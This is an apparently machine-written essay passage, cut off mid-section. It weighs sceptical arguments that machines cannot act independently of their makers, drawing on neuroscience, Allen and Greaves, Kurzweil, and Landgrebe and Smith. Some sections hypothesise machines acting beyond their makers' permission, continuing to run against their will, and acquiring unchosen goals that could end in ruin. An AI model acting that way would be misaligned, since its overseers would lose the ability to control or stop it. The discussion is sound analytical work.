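# Whether a machine as complex as the brain could act independently of its makers

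## What the question means

Philosophers of artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether a machine could act independently of its makers. One common answer is that brains produce independent, purposeful behaviour, but an artificial brain that does so is unlikely because the human brain is enormously complex and nobody knows its wiring well enough to reproduce it. The usual reply is that a machine that does only some of what a brain does may still behave in ways its makers neither planned nor wanted.

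There are two other positions in this debate. Some critics hold that no computer can model a mind, however much neuroscientists learn. Others hold that a machine only ever does what its makers built it to do, so the idea of its independence is confused. All four positions depend on some facts about brains and networks, and on the word "independent", which people use in several ways.

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

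A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes how one neuron usually signals another. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical spike runs down a long fibre called the axon. At the far end, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, raising or lowering its voltage and so making it more or less likely to fire. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse, and the expected size of the voltage change is called the synaptic weight. This weight changes with the past activity of both neurons, and these changes are thought to be a large part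 of how brains learn.

The standard estimate that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons is less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains. The sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval for the mean in men, by his calculation, runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same method on five elderly women and got a range of 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), who helped devise the counting method, defended the estimate in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The disagreement matters little to the debate about machines, since 61 billion neurons would be about as hard to copy as 99 billion.

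Estimates of the number of synapses are much rougher. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collected published figures that range from 1,000 to about 30,000 synapses per neuron, and cited a standard textbook that puts the total near 100 trillion. Part of the spread is real variation. One study that Nowinski cites found about 16,000 synapses per neuron in one layer of the cortex and more than 56,000 in another, and the number also differs between people and changes with experience. AI Impacts, in *Scale of the Human Brain*, estimates 180 to 320 trillion synapses in total. It also mentions that others give a wider range, 100 to 1,000 trillion, but it could find no stated basis for that range. These estimates hardly support a figure more precise than "hundreds of trillions."

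A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists have completed connectomes only for small animals, not for humans. One of these maps covers a fruit fly with 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, according to Scientific American's *The brain, solved*. Even a finished map is less than a working brain, because it does not directly show how strongly each neuron affects the others in the living animal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap for the fly. Sceptics who say that we do not know the brain's wiring may mean that the map is missing or that it would not be enough, and both are true at present.

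### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network resembles this arrangement in little more than outline. It is a program made of many simple connected units, which Scientific American describes as stand-ins for neurons. In a typical network, each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the total.

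Training sets the strengths of a network's connections. In the most common kind of training, the network processes an example and a procedure measures how much the output differs from the desired one. Backpropagation then works backwards from the error to calculate, for every connection, whether a slightly higher or lower strength would have reduced it. Training adjusts all the strengths slightly, then repeats the cycle over many examples. The makers choose the examples and the measure of error, and they can read every strength in the finished network, but they may still not understand how it works. Carlsmith notes that networks which perform complex tasks are hard to interpret even though researchers can inspect every part of them, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

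Brains probably do not learn by backpropagation. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of training methods inspired by biology, gives the main reasons. Backpropagation needs exact calculations of how the error depends on each connection. It also sends error signals back using the same connection strengths that carried the signal forward, whereas real synapses generally work in one direction. And the correction at each layer depends on the output of the entire network, which has no obvious counterpart in biology. The hardware also differs. According to *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025), a brain runs on a few watts of glucose and stores information in the same cells that process it, while conventional computers separate memory from processing and use far more energy.

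Although artificial neural networks share a name with the brain's networks, building a capable one is not a step towards copying a brain, and slow progress in copying brains need not slow the development of artificial networks.

### Emulation and functional imitation

Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model, a network that produces text, trained on one person's diary. The model may write new entries in the same style and with the same opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. A faithful copy of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

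The copied brain is an emulation: a model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal workings at a chosen level of detail, which might be whole neurons or single molecules. The diary model is a functional imitation, a machine that does some of what a brain does by whatever means, without copying its wiring. (Zanichelli and colleagues call it a "simulation". Their term covers models that match a target's outputs; a functional imitation may match only a few of them.)

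How good an imitation has to be depends on what someone wants or fears from it. The invented memory would make the diary model worthless to a biographer, but it might hardly matter to a forger who wanted letters in the writer's name.

### Four senses of independence

*Unforeseen action* is behaviour that the makers did not predict. A pocket chess computer routinely behaves this way. Its programmer wrote the rules by which it chooses a move, but in most positions could not predict the move without running the program.

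*Unauthorised action* is behaviour that goes against the makers' instructions or beyond what they permitted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to stay out of the nursery might drive in because strong sunlight has blinded its boundary sensor.

*Self-sustaining operation* means continuing to run without the makers' resources or consent. A solar-powered buoy does this to a small degree if it keeps transmitting after the company that launched it has gone bankrupt and can no longer switch it off.

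*Ends of its own* are goals that neither the makers nor the users gave the machine. No everyday machine is a clear example. A thermostat has a goal in a limited sense, but the householder sets it. It would have an end of its own if it came to work for something else, such as keeping its own circuits warm even when that left the bedroom cold. Neuroscientists disagree about whether this is possible. In Stanford Medicine's *Can we get along?*, a set of interviews with four of them, Bill Newsome could not see how the current style of AI could have purposes other than those a human programs into it. He allowed that a machine with a mobile body and a need to survive might, over time, change the goals it started with. His colleague Ivan Soltesz expected AI eventually to do everything that humans can.

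Newsome's wording implies that a machine gets its goals from programming. That is doubtful for a trained network, because nobody programs the connection strengths that determine what it does, and training might leave it pursuing a goal that no one chose.

A machine can be independent in one of these senses without being independent in the others. The chess computer's surprising move is what its owner bought it to produce. The vacuum cleaner's manufacturer may know about the sunlight problem, in which case the trip to the nursery is unauthorised but foreseen. The buoy is doing what its designers intended, but for longer than anyone now wants, and the wayward thermostat would stop if somebody cut the power. So a proof that machines cannot have ends of their own would not show that they stay within their instructions, and the fact that a machine surprises its makers is not evidence that it could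 keep running against their will.

Consciousness is a separate question. None of the four definitions mentions it, and a machine could meet any of the first three without being conscious.

### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in place, the sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Independent action needs something as complex as a brain.
2. To build something that complex, one must reproduce the brain's wiring.
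3. The wiring is not known well enough to reproduce.

So a machine that acts independently is unlikely.

Premise (3) is the best supported. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and concluded that the present understanding of how brains process information is "extremely limited". But (3) is only about the present, so to reach a conclusion about the future, the sceptic also needs a reason to think this ignorance will last. Someone making the counterargument can accept (3), and even accept that neuroscientists will stay ignorant for a century, and still reject (1) or (2).

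Whether premise (1) is plausible depends on what independence means. If it means unforeseen action, the premise is false, as the chess computer shows. The vacuum cleaner shows that it is also false for the mildest kind of unauthorised action. A sceptic could still make the narrower claim that only something like a brain can make plans, work around obstacles and persist when people try to interfere. This claim is more interesting, and household examples cannot refute it. Premise (1) looks strongest if independence means having ends of one's own, because the only clear cases so far are animals with brains.

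Someone who accepts (1) can still deny (2), because independence may take great complexity without taking the particular kind that evolution produced in the brain. Carlsmith separates two demands that (2) combines, that a machine perform the brain's tasks and that it do so in a brain-like way. He compares the brain to the only bridge across a local river. A builder planning a second bridge in brick can learn a good deal from the first, even if the first is steel, but it doesn't show that bridges have to be steel. The page *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a 2025 book by the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same point with an example from chess. The computer Deep Blue found winning moves in a very different way from the champion Garry Kasparov.

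Neither comparison settles the matter. Chess is one narrow task, and a second way to play it well does not guarantee a second way to do everything else that brains do. The bridge comparison assumes a builder who knows how to work in brick, and Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create, however powerful the computers. But the comparisons do show that (2) needs an argument other than our ignorance of the brain's wiring.

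Someone could reject (3) and still hold that no computer can model a mind, since that view does not depend on how much anyone knows about the wiring. But they would have to show that a machine without a mind cannot act independently in the sense at issue.

If the sceptics are right, this rules out one way of losing control of machines, in which a machine itself does what its makers forbid and they cannot stop it. People could still use obedient machines to do harm, or give them foolish instructions. If the sceptics are wrong, gaps in neuroscience offer no protection. *If Anyone Builds It* takes the bleakest view, that AI systems are likely to end up with goals that neither developers nor users asked for, and that this could end in ruin whether or not the machines are conscious or have any other special human quality. The question matters in practice even on a much less bleak view. A government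 that relied on the sceptical argument would be treating a gap in brain science as a safety measure, and it would want to be sure that (1) and (2) hold for unauthorised action and self-sustaining operation, the two senses that bear most directly on control.

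## The argument that the brain is too complex and too little understood to copy

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who later funded a large brain research institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves gave a reason to think that our ignorance of the brain would last. Their essay in MIT Technology Review, "The Singularity Isn't Near", responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity around 2045. The singularity is a supposed point after which machines surpass human abilities by so much that nobody can foresee what follows. Kurzweil based his date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the observation that information technologies tend to improve exponentially.

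Allen and Greaves objected that this law only describes past progress, and that laws of that kind "will work until they don't". *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints the passage. In *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes their forecast that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

### Three routes to human-level software

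Faster computers would not be enough, since somebody would also have to produce the software to run on them. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines the essay's reasoning. Developers could get software with human abilities by understanding the brain scientifically and programming what they learned, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

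In their view, scientists were only scraping the surface of human cognition, so neuroscience would have to speed up enormously to understand the brain in time, and they saw no sign of that happening. Discoveries about the brain come irregularly, and the big ones make researchers reopen questions they thought they had settled. Their examples of such discoveries were long-term potentiation (a lasting strengthening of a synapse after heavy use), the arrangement of the cortex in columns of cells, and neuroplasticity (the brain's capacity to reorganise itself). Nobody could have predicted when any of these discoveries would come.

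Allen and Greaves argued that duplicating a brain would still require understanding how it works. In an example quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let a programmer simulate its flight in various conditions. The programmer would also have to know how everything functions together, such as how the feathers bend under load and what the muscles do in a gust. Similarly, a brain scan could not run as a program until someone added a description of how each kind of cell behaves. Allen and Greaves did not see that knowledge growing exponentially either.

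Building from scratch meant AI research as it stood in 2011, when programs did well at narrow tasks and failed outside them. A commenter in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* recalls one of the essay's examples: programs of the time could not infer that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance. Allen and Greaves thought developers would need a deep scientific understanding of cognition to do better. If so, building from scratch is hardly a separate route, because developers would have to wait for that understanding anyway.

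### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves attributed this slowness to what they called the complexity brake. The economist Arnold Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes the central passage. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance reveals more that they must understand. The brain is an extreme case. Allen and Greaves wrote that evolution and environmental factors have refined each of its circuits individually, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, and someone who understands one understands the rest. The closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, and understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

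Kling thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that a good theory can make the world simpler, as Newton's did. Another replied that Newton had uncovered unknown complications. Both have a point about physics, but a physicist in 1650 could not have used either argument to predict whether a new theory would make the world look simpler or more complicated.

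Even if the brake is real, its effect on a forecast depends on how steeply the difficulty rises. Suppose that total research effort doubles every two years. If reaching level *N* of understanding takes *N*² units of effort, understanding grows as the square root of effort and doubles every four years, which is slower but still exponential. If each further level instead doubles the total effort required, so that level *N* takes 2^*N* units, understanding rises by one level every two years, which is linear. The AI researcher François Chollet, in *The Singularity is not coming*, thinks that science in general is like this, with linear progress despite exponentially growing resources.

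The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, made a similar calculation about machines that design their own successors. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the machine's own intelligence. Difficulty that rose this fast would prevent runaway self-improvement, though people could go on improving machines at their own pace.

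Allen and Greaves did not say which kind of curve they had in mind. AI Impacts complains in its comments on the essay that it is hard to tell from such qualitative claims whether slow progress will fail to cover a long distance by a particular date.

### One neuron and one microprocessor

Later research supports the sceptics better than anything in the essay does. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) tried to measure how complicated a single neuron is by finding out how large an artificial neural network must be to do the same job.

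Beniaguev and colleagues started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, one of the large neurons that carry signals out of the region. They sent random patterns of spikes to the model's 1,278 synapses and recorded, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and when the cell fired. They then trained artificial neural networks of various sizes to predict that output from the same input. A close match required a network with five to eight layers of units.

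Much of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which passes current freely only when a neurotransmitter has arrived and the membrane is already partly excited. Neighbouring synapses can therefore amplify each other's signals, and the effect of each signal depends on where and when the others arrive. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) was enough.

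A neuron is therefore much more complex than the artificial unit that shares its name, and an emulation that replaced each neuron with one such unit would probably be wrong from the start. But the network was copying a model of one cell type, and that model may omit things that living cells do. A working copy of a brain also may not need to predict every spike to the millisecond. And the network learned to imitate the neuron's function well from examples alone, without anyone writing down the rules by which the neuron's branches combine their signals.

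In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording analysed a computer chip as though it were a brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and which engineers understand completely. Enthusiasts had photographed it and reconstructed its wiring, and the resulting simulation contained 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment, which gave them better data than any neuroscientist has ever had.

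"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes using the methods of neuroscience to study a simulated chip that ran three video games. Sorting the transistors by their connections did not show what the parts were for. The researchers then removed the transistors one at a time, much as neurologists study patients with damage to one area. A little under half of the removals made no difference, about as many stopped all three games, and the rest stopped only one or two. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, though the results could easily be read that way. Each does a small logical job, such as part of an addition, that one game needs at a moment when another does not.

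Jonas and Kording also compared the switching of single transistors with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. Some transistors were strongly "tuned" to that brightness, but this explained nothing about their function. Averaging activity over regions of the chip gave rhythms like those in brain recordings. A statistical method for reducing the data to a few patterns picked out some real signals, including the chip's clock. None of the methods revealed how the processor is organised, which any textbook on the chip explains. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves data between small stores called registers and the circuit that does the arithmetic.

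Brains differ from microprocessors, so methods that fail on a microprocessor might work better on a brain. Brains have no central clock, for example, and damage to them is often much less catastrophic. But the study suggests that neuroscientists might not understand the brain even if they had all the data about it.

The same study poses another problem for Allen and Greaves, because Jonas and Kording's simulated chip worked. The enthusiasts had copied the wiring and knew that a transistor is a switch, and the copy ran the games. Nobody needed to understand Donkey Kong, or even the processor's overall design, to make it work.

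Advocates of emulation have long expected to copy brains without understanding them as whole systems. A 2008 report by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, included a section headed "Little need for whole-system understanding". In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) likewise argued against the essay that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

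The journalist Tim Lee, in a passage that Hanson quotes in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, explained why copying a chip might be a special case. People designed the chip to a specification that defines which details matter, so a copyist can ignore the rest. Nobody has written a specification for the brain. Hanson still expects that the brain does not depend on every chemical detail, because it is a robust signal-processing system. He may be right, but someone has to find out which details matter for every type of cell, and Beniaguev and colleagues' result suggests that the list will not be short. Allen and Greaves's objection to duplication therefore still holds in part, because a copyist has to do a great deal of work to understand the parts, though not the whole.

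### Kurzweil's reply and the genome

Within days, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen had apparently not read the book he was attacking, since he cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the book's replies to critics. To defend the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil compared technology to a gas. No one can predict the path of a single molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the gas as a whole very well. Similarly, he argued, the overall trend in technology is predictable even though single inventions are not. If one technology reaches its limit, as the vacuum tube did in the 1950s, researchers move to another and the trend continues.

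This defends forecasts about computing power better than it defends forecasts about neuroscience. The price of a calculation is a single quantity that people have measured for decades. Scientists have no comparable measure of how much of the brain they understand, so forecasters have no trend to extend.

Hanson remarks in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* ("ems" is Hanson's word for emulated people) that Kurzweil agreed with Allen and Greaves on one point: simulating the brain from a scan alone, without understanding how it processes information, was not the way forward. Kurzweil wanted to learn how types of neuron work and how the brain's modules connect, then use the same methods in AI. But he thought there was less to learn than Allen and Greaves believed. He argued that if evolution had shaped every circuit individually, the brain's design would run to hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than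 the genome, which contains that design, can hold.

The arithmetic is simple. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, the rungs of the DNA ladder. Each position holds one of four letters, so recording it takes two bits, and a byte is eight bits:

- 3.2 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6.4 billion bits
- 6.4 billion bits ÷ 8 = 800 million bytes, or 800 megabytes

Much of the sequence is repetitive, so Kurzweil thought it could be compressed much further without loss. He estimated the compressed size at 23 million bytes in *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, on the website Edge, 30 to 100 million in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, and about 50 million in a passage that Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes.

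A full list of the brain's connections would have 100 trillion entries, taking the low figure. Recording where one connection leads means identifying one neuron among 86 billion, which takes 37 bits, because 2^36 is too few and 2^37 is about 137 billion. The list would therefore take up about 460 trillion bytes. That is more than half a million times the size of the whole genome before any compression, so the genome cannot contain a wiring diagram.

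The compressed figures are doubtful. Most repeats in human DNA are imperfect copies, and DNA compression programs typically save only about a fifth, which would leave more than 600 megabytes. Kurzweil's numbers make more sense as an estimate of the functional part of the genome. Rands and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, estimated that natural selection preserves 8.2% of the genome, or about 66 of the 800 megabytes. But his argument doesn't depend on the compression, because even 800 megabytes is far too little.

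Kurzweil argued that so small a genome can produce so large a brain because the brain repeats the same modules many times. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, contains a module of four types of neuron that recurs, by his count, about ten billion times. He thought the cortex was built the same way, from a more complicated module repeated about a billion times. The genome needs to specify each module only once, along with rules for growing and connecting the copies. Under these rules, the arrangement starts out partly random and then organises itself.

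The biologist PZ Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, had attacked an earlier version of this argument. He argued that measuring the information that starts a process does not limit the complexity of the result if later interactions keep adding information. Counting the transistors in an Intel processor, for example, reveals nothing about how much information is in the games and operating systems that run on it. Myers also denied that the brain's modules are interchangeable. The pyramidal neurons of the cortex share a general form, but he wrote that each one is "as unique as a snowflake", that these differences matter, and that the genome contains no blueprint for them.

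Kurzweil's calculation leaves out the role of development. An engineer could not read the design of a brain directly from the genome, because what a cell does with a gene depends on the cell's chemistry, its neighbours and its place in the embryo, all of which result from earlier steps. Even with the complete sequence, the engineer would still need a fertilised egg and a womb, or a simulation of them detailed enough to get the chemistry right, to produce a brain. A short program can produce a very complicated result, but only on a machine that can run it, and the machine that runs a genome is a developing organism. According to Skepticblog, Kurzweil and Myers agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. Kurzweil said he had never proposed it and was only estimating how complicated the design was.

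Kurzweil has a good case on that narrower point. Evolution cannot have specified 100 trillion connections one at a time in 800 megabytes. Allen and Greaves's sentence about individually refined circuits would be false if it referred to evolution alone, but they wrote "evolution and environmental factors", and experience can supply what the genome lacks. Kurzweil allowed that learning adds a good deal of information, and said that the same is true of AI systems. This also answers Myers's processor analogy, since the games a chip runs are like the things a brain learns, which nobody had said the genome contains.

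Kurzweil did not show that a compact design is easy to discover. The rules for growing a brain might fit on a compact disc and still take centuries to work out, particularly if the only way to see what they do is to grow a brain. But he did identify a possible shortcut. If most of the detail in an adult brain comes from learning, someone who wants a machine with similar abilities might not need to copy that detail and could instead build something simple that learns.

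### What the forecast supported

Kurzweil has not moved his 2045 date for the singularity, which is more than eighteen years away as of October 2026. The publisher's description of one of his later books repeats the date and says AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade. It is too early to judge the forecast, but the routes to the singularity have advanced at different speeds.

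Building from scratch has progressed much faster than understanding the brain or duplicating it. Developers trained large artificial neural networks, which now easily make the inference about the tightrope walker, without the deep science of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought they would need. Understanding has been about as slow as they predicted, and duplication has got as far as the fruit fly's connectome. The commenter who recalled the tightrope example complained in 2011 that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence. That now looks like the most perceptive criticism of the essay, more so than Kurzweil's, because Kurzweil was also looking for biologically inspired methods.

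A defender of the essay can reply that these networks are not equivalent to a brain, and that the brake may still slow progress toward one. That is possible, but the reply gives up the claim that the science has to come before the software.

Allen and Greaves argued that machines like this are a long way off, rather than unlikely ever to exist. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they supposed that a singularity "might one day occur", but added that it would be a very long time coming. Their whole case is about the rate of progress. A slow rate can make copying a brain unlikely by a given date, but even linear progress reaches a fixed target eventually. To conclude that nobody will ever copy a brain, one would need a reason for progress to stop short, such as a limit on what people can comprehend or are prepared to spend. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, a blog post, leans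 towards a mental limit and says the job calls for "a much smarter breed of human", but stops short of calling it impossible.

Some critics have made stronger claims, such as the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, who called the singularity "a very unlikely idea" in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*. The philosopher David Thorstad is more typical of recent work. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the hypothesis rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. The hypothesis is that machines which improve themselves will quickly become far more intelligent than people, so his argument is again mainly about speed.

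Allen and Greaves were arguing against the singularity, in which machines surpass people at everything. Whether machines could act independently is a separate question, so a sceptic who uses their argument to show that machines will stay under control must still defend premise (1), that independent action needs something as complex as a brain.

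## The argument that no computer can model a mind

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mathematically impossible. Unlike Allen and Greaves, they give a reason why progress would stop short however long researchers keep trying. Landgrebe founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as Hastings (2024) points out in *In Our Own Image*. Most writers use "AGI" for a machine that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Landgrebe and Smith also apply it to a machine that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do.

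Landgrebe and Smith kept their core argument after the release of ChatGPT, in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025). In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they defended it against its main theoretical objections. They also criticised the benchmark scores that developers cite as evidence of progress, though they admitted that faulty benchmarks would not prove their thesis.

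They describe their position as a version of strict materialism, on which the mind contains nothing non-physical and the brain is a physical system like any other. They think a computer cannot model the brain because people have no mathematics that can describe such a system as a whole.

### From complex systems to impossibility

Their argument has four premises:

- Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, in a strict sense of "complex".
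- Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
- Computers can only run mathematical models.
- The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to model the system that produces it in humans.

So AGI is impossible.

The last premise is easy to overlook. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes it from the book's opening pages: the only way is "a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system". Without this premise, the others show only that no computer can run a full model of a human being, and a machine might still be intelligent in some other way. Premise (2) of the sceptical argument from the brain's wiring has the same weakness.

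In the strict sense, "complex" does not mean "complicated". Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A large language model is extremely complicated, but they class it as a logic system because it amounts to one very long equation. A nuclear reactor is also a logic system, but it becomes a complex one if it gets out of control.

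Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that the book ascribes to complex systems:

- The system's parts and boundaries change over time, and new kinds of part can appear.
- Different parts interact in different ways, as the proteins in a cell do, and a part can change its role. In Newton's mechanics, by contrast, mass and velocity are enough to describe every collision.
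- Several of the basic forces of physics act together.
- The system is non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages are a poor guide to the path it will take.
- A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- The line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving.
- It is chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

A human being plausibly has most of these features, and the book argues that a conversation does too. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Ragnar Fjelland, 2024) repeats one of the book's examples, the problem of how long to pause before replying. The right length depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner, a cocktail party or an argument among Parisian intellectuals, on their social standing, and on whether one of them has just looked at his phone. No one has a formula for this, and according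 to the book, no one will.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, explains that they call a model "adequate and synoptic" if its predictions are accurate enough to rely on in the context where someone needs them. The model does not have to be flawless. They think biologists cannot meet even this standard for the simplest organisms. Their example, which Fjelland reports, is an archaeum, a single-celled organism in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact.

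The argument does not involve computers until its third premise. A program carries out an algorithm, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so without an adequate model there is nothing suitable to run. Faster hardware would not help, and neither would a quantum computer, which might run some algorithms faster but could compute only the functions that an ordinary computer can.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

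Landgrebe and Smith call the lack of ergodicity the heart of their argument. Ergodicity concerns two ways of taking an average. One is to follow a single molecule in a bottle of water for a very long time and record the fraction of time it spends in the top half. The other is to take a snapshot of all the molecules and measure the fraction that are in the top half. In an idealised bottle in perfect equilibrium, the two methods give the same answer, and the molecules' movement is called ergodic. In a non-ergodic process the answers can differ, so what is true on average across many cases may be false of almost every individual case.

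They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is equally likely to grow to 1.5 times what it was or shrink to 0.6 times. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original stake. Over two rounds that is a loss of 10%, and per round the multiplier is √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

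Suppose four players start with £100 each and play two rounds, each with a different one of the four possible sequences of wins and losses. They finish with £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, which is exactly two rounds of 5% growth, yet three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected average is over £13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 pence. Only about one player in seven is ahead by then, and a few very lucky ones hold most of the money. If everyone keeps playing, the share of players who are ahead shrinks towards zero.

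The gamble shows how an average can mislead, but it can still be modelled mathematically. Its rule never changes and fits in one line of code, and anyone with a calculator can work out what will happen to a typical player. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably accept that it is much simpler than a real complex system, and warn against concluding from it that other non-ergodic processes are just as regular. But this means that non-ergodicity alone cannot show that a computer can't model a mind, and the argument has to rest mostly on the other features of complex systems.

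### What this means for machine learning

A language model learns from a sample of things that people have already written. During training, its developers try to make the average error on the examples small:

training error = (1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Here *f* is the network, each *x* is an example input, each *y* is the output the developers want for that input, and ℓ measures how far the network's output is from *y*. Users care about the true error, which is the expected value of ℓ over the cases the network will handle in use. A low training error is good evidence of a low true error if there are enough examples for the size of the network and if the training cases and the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each sort of case is as likely in use as in training.

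Landgrebe and Smith argue that this last condition always fails for human intelligence, because people and their surroundings keep changing in new ways, so no sample of past behaviour adequately represents future behaviour. Walid Saba (2022), reviewing *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, gives the example of self-driving cars. However much traffic data a developer collects, the cars may collectively change how traffic works, which would make the data out of date.

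The problem is real, and machine-learning researchers call it distribution shift, but it does not follow from non-ergodicity. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic, because the long-run share of heads will be 90% or 10%, while the average over many draws from the bag is 50%. Yet the chosen coin's odds never change, and a simple program could usually identify the coin within a few tosses. To show that machines cannot learn human behaviour, Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim that human behaviour changes in ways that no earlier data would help anyone anticipate.

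Even the stronger claim would show only that a low training error does not guarantee good performance when the future differs from the training data. The machine may still do well, perhaps because the new situations share some structure with the old ones. People must manage in a similar way, since nobody's childhood is a representative sample of their adult life. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people cope with new situations without preparation. They say that this ability is what intelligence is, and attribute it to the brain being a complex system itself. That may be right, but it does not follow from the mathematics of training error.

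### The universal approximation theorem

Defenders of AGI have a theorem of their own. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, if the layer has enough units. In the version that Landgrebe and Smith give, the network computes

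*g*(*x*) = *C* · σ(*A* · *x* + *b*)

where *A* and *C* hold the strengths of the connections into and out of the hidden layer, *b* shifts the input to each hidden unit, and σ is a fixed function that each of these units applies. For any target *f* and any margin of error ε, some choice of *A*, *b* and *C* keeps *g*(*x*) within ε of *f*(*x*) for every input in the range. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what an agent perceives to what it does, a large enough network can therefore represent it.

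They reply that the theorem proves only that suitable connection strengths exist, not that training on a finite set of examples would find them. This is correct, so the theorem alone cannot show that AGI is achievable. They add that the theorem assumes the network is approximating a fixed function over a bounded range, whereas living things face open and changing conditions.

The point about stability is less convincing. If someone answers the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, their answer is not a stable function of the question. It may still be a stable function of everything that has happened to them, and a network can take a long history as input. Language models already do this on a small scale, since each reply depends on the conversation so far. A whole life would be an enormous input, and nobody could collect examples that covered it, but this is again the problem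 of finding the right connection strengths.

### Simulating the brain as a physical system

A more ambitious objection starts from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, and the machine Deutsch had in mind was a quantum computer. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could in principle simulate it. In quantum mechanics, the operator

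*U*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/ħ)

turns the state of an isolated system at one time into its state after a further time *t*. *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and so determines how it changes, *i* is the square root of −1, and ħ is a constant of nature.

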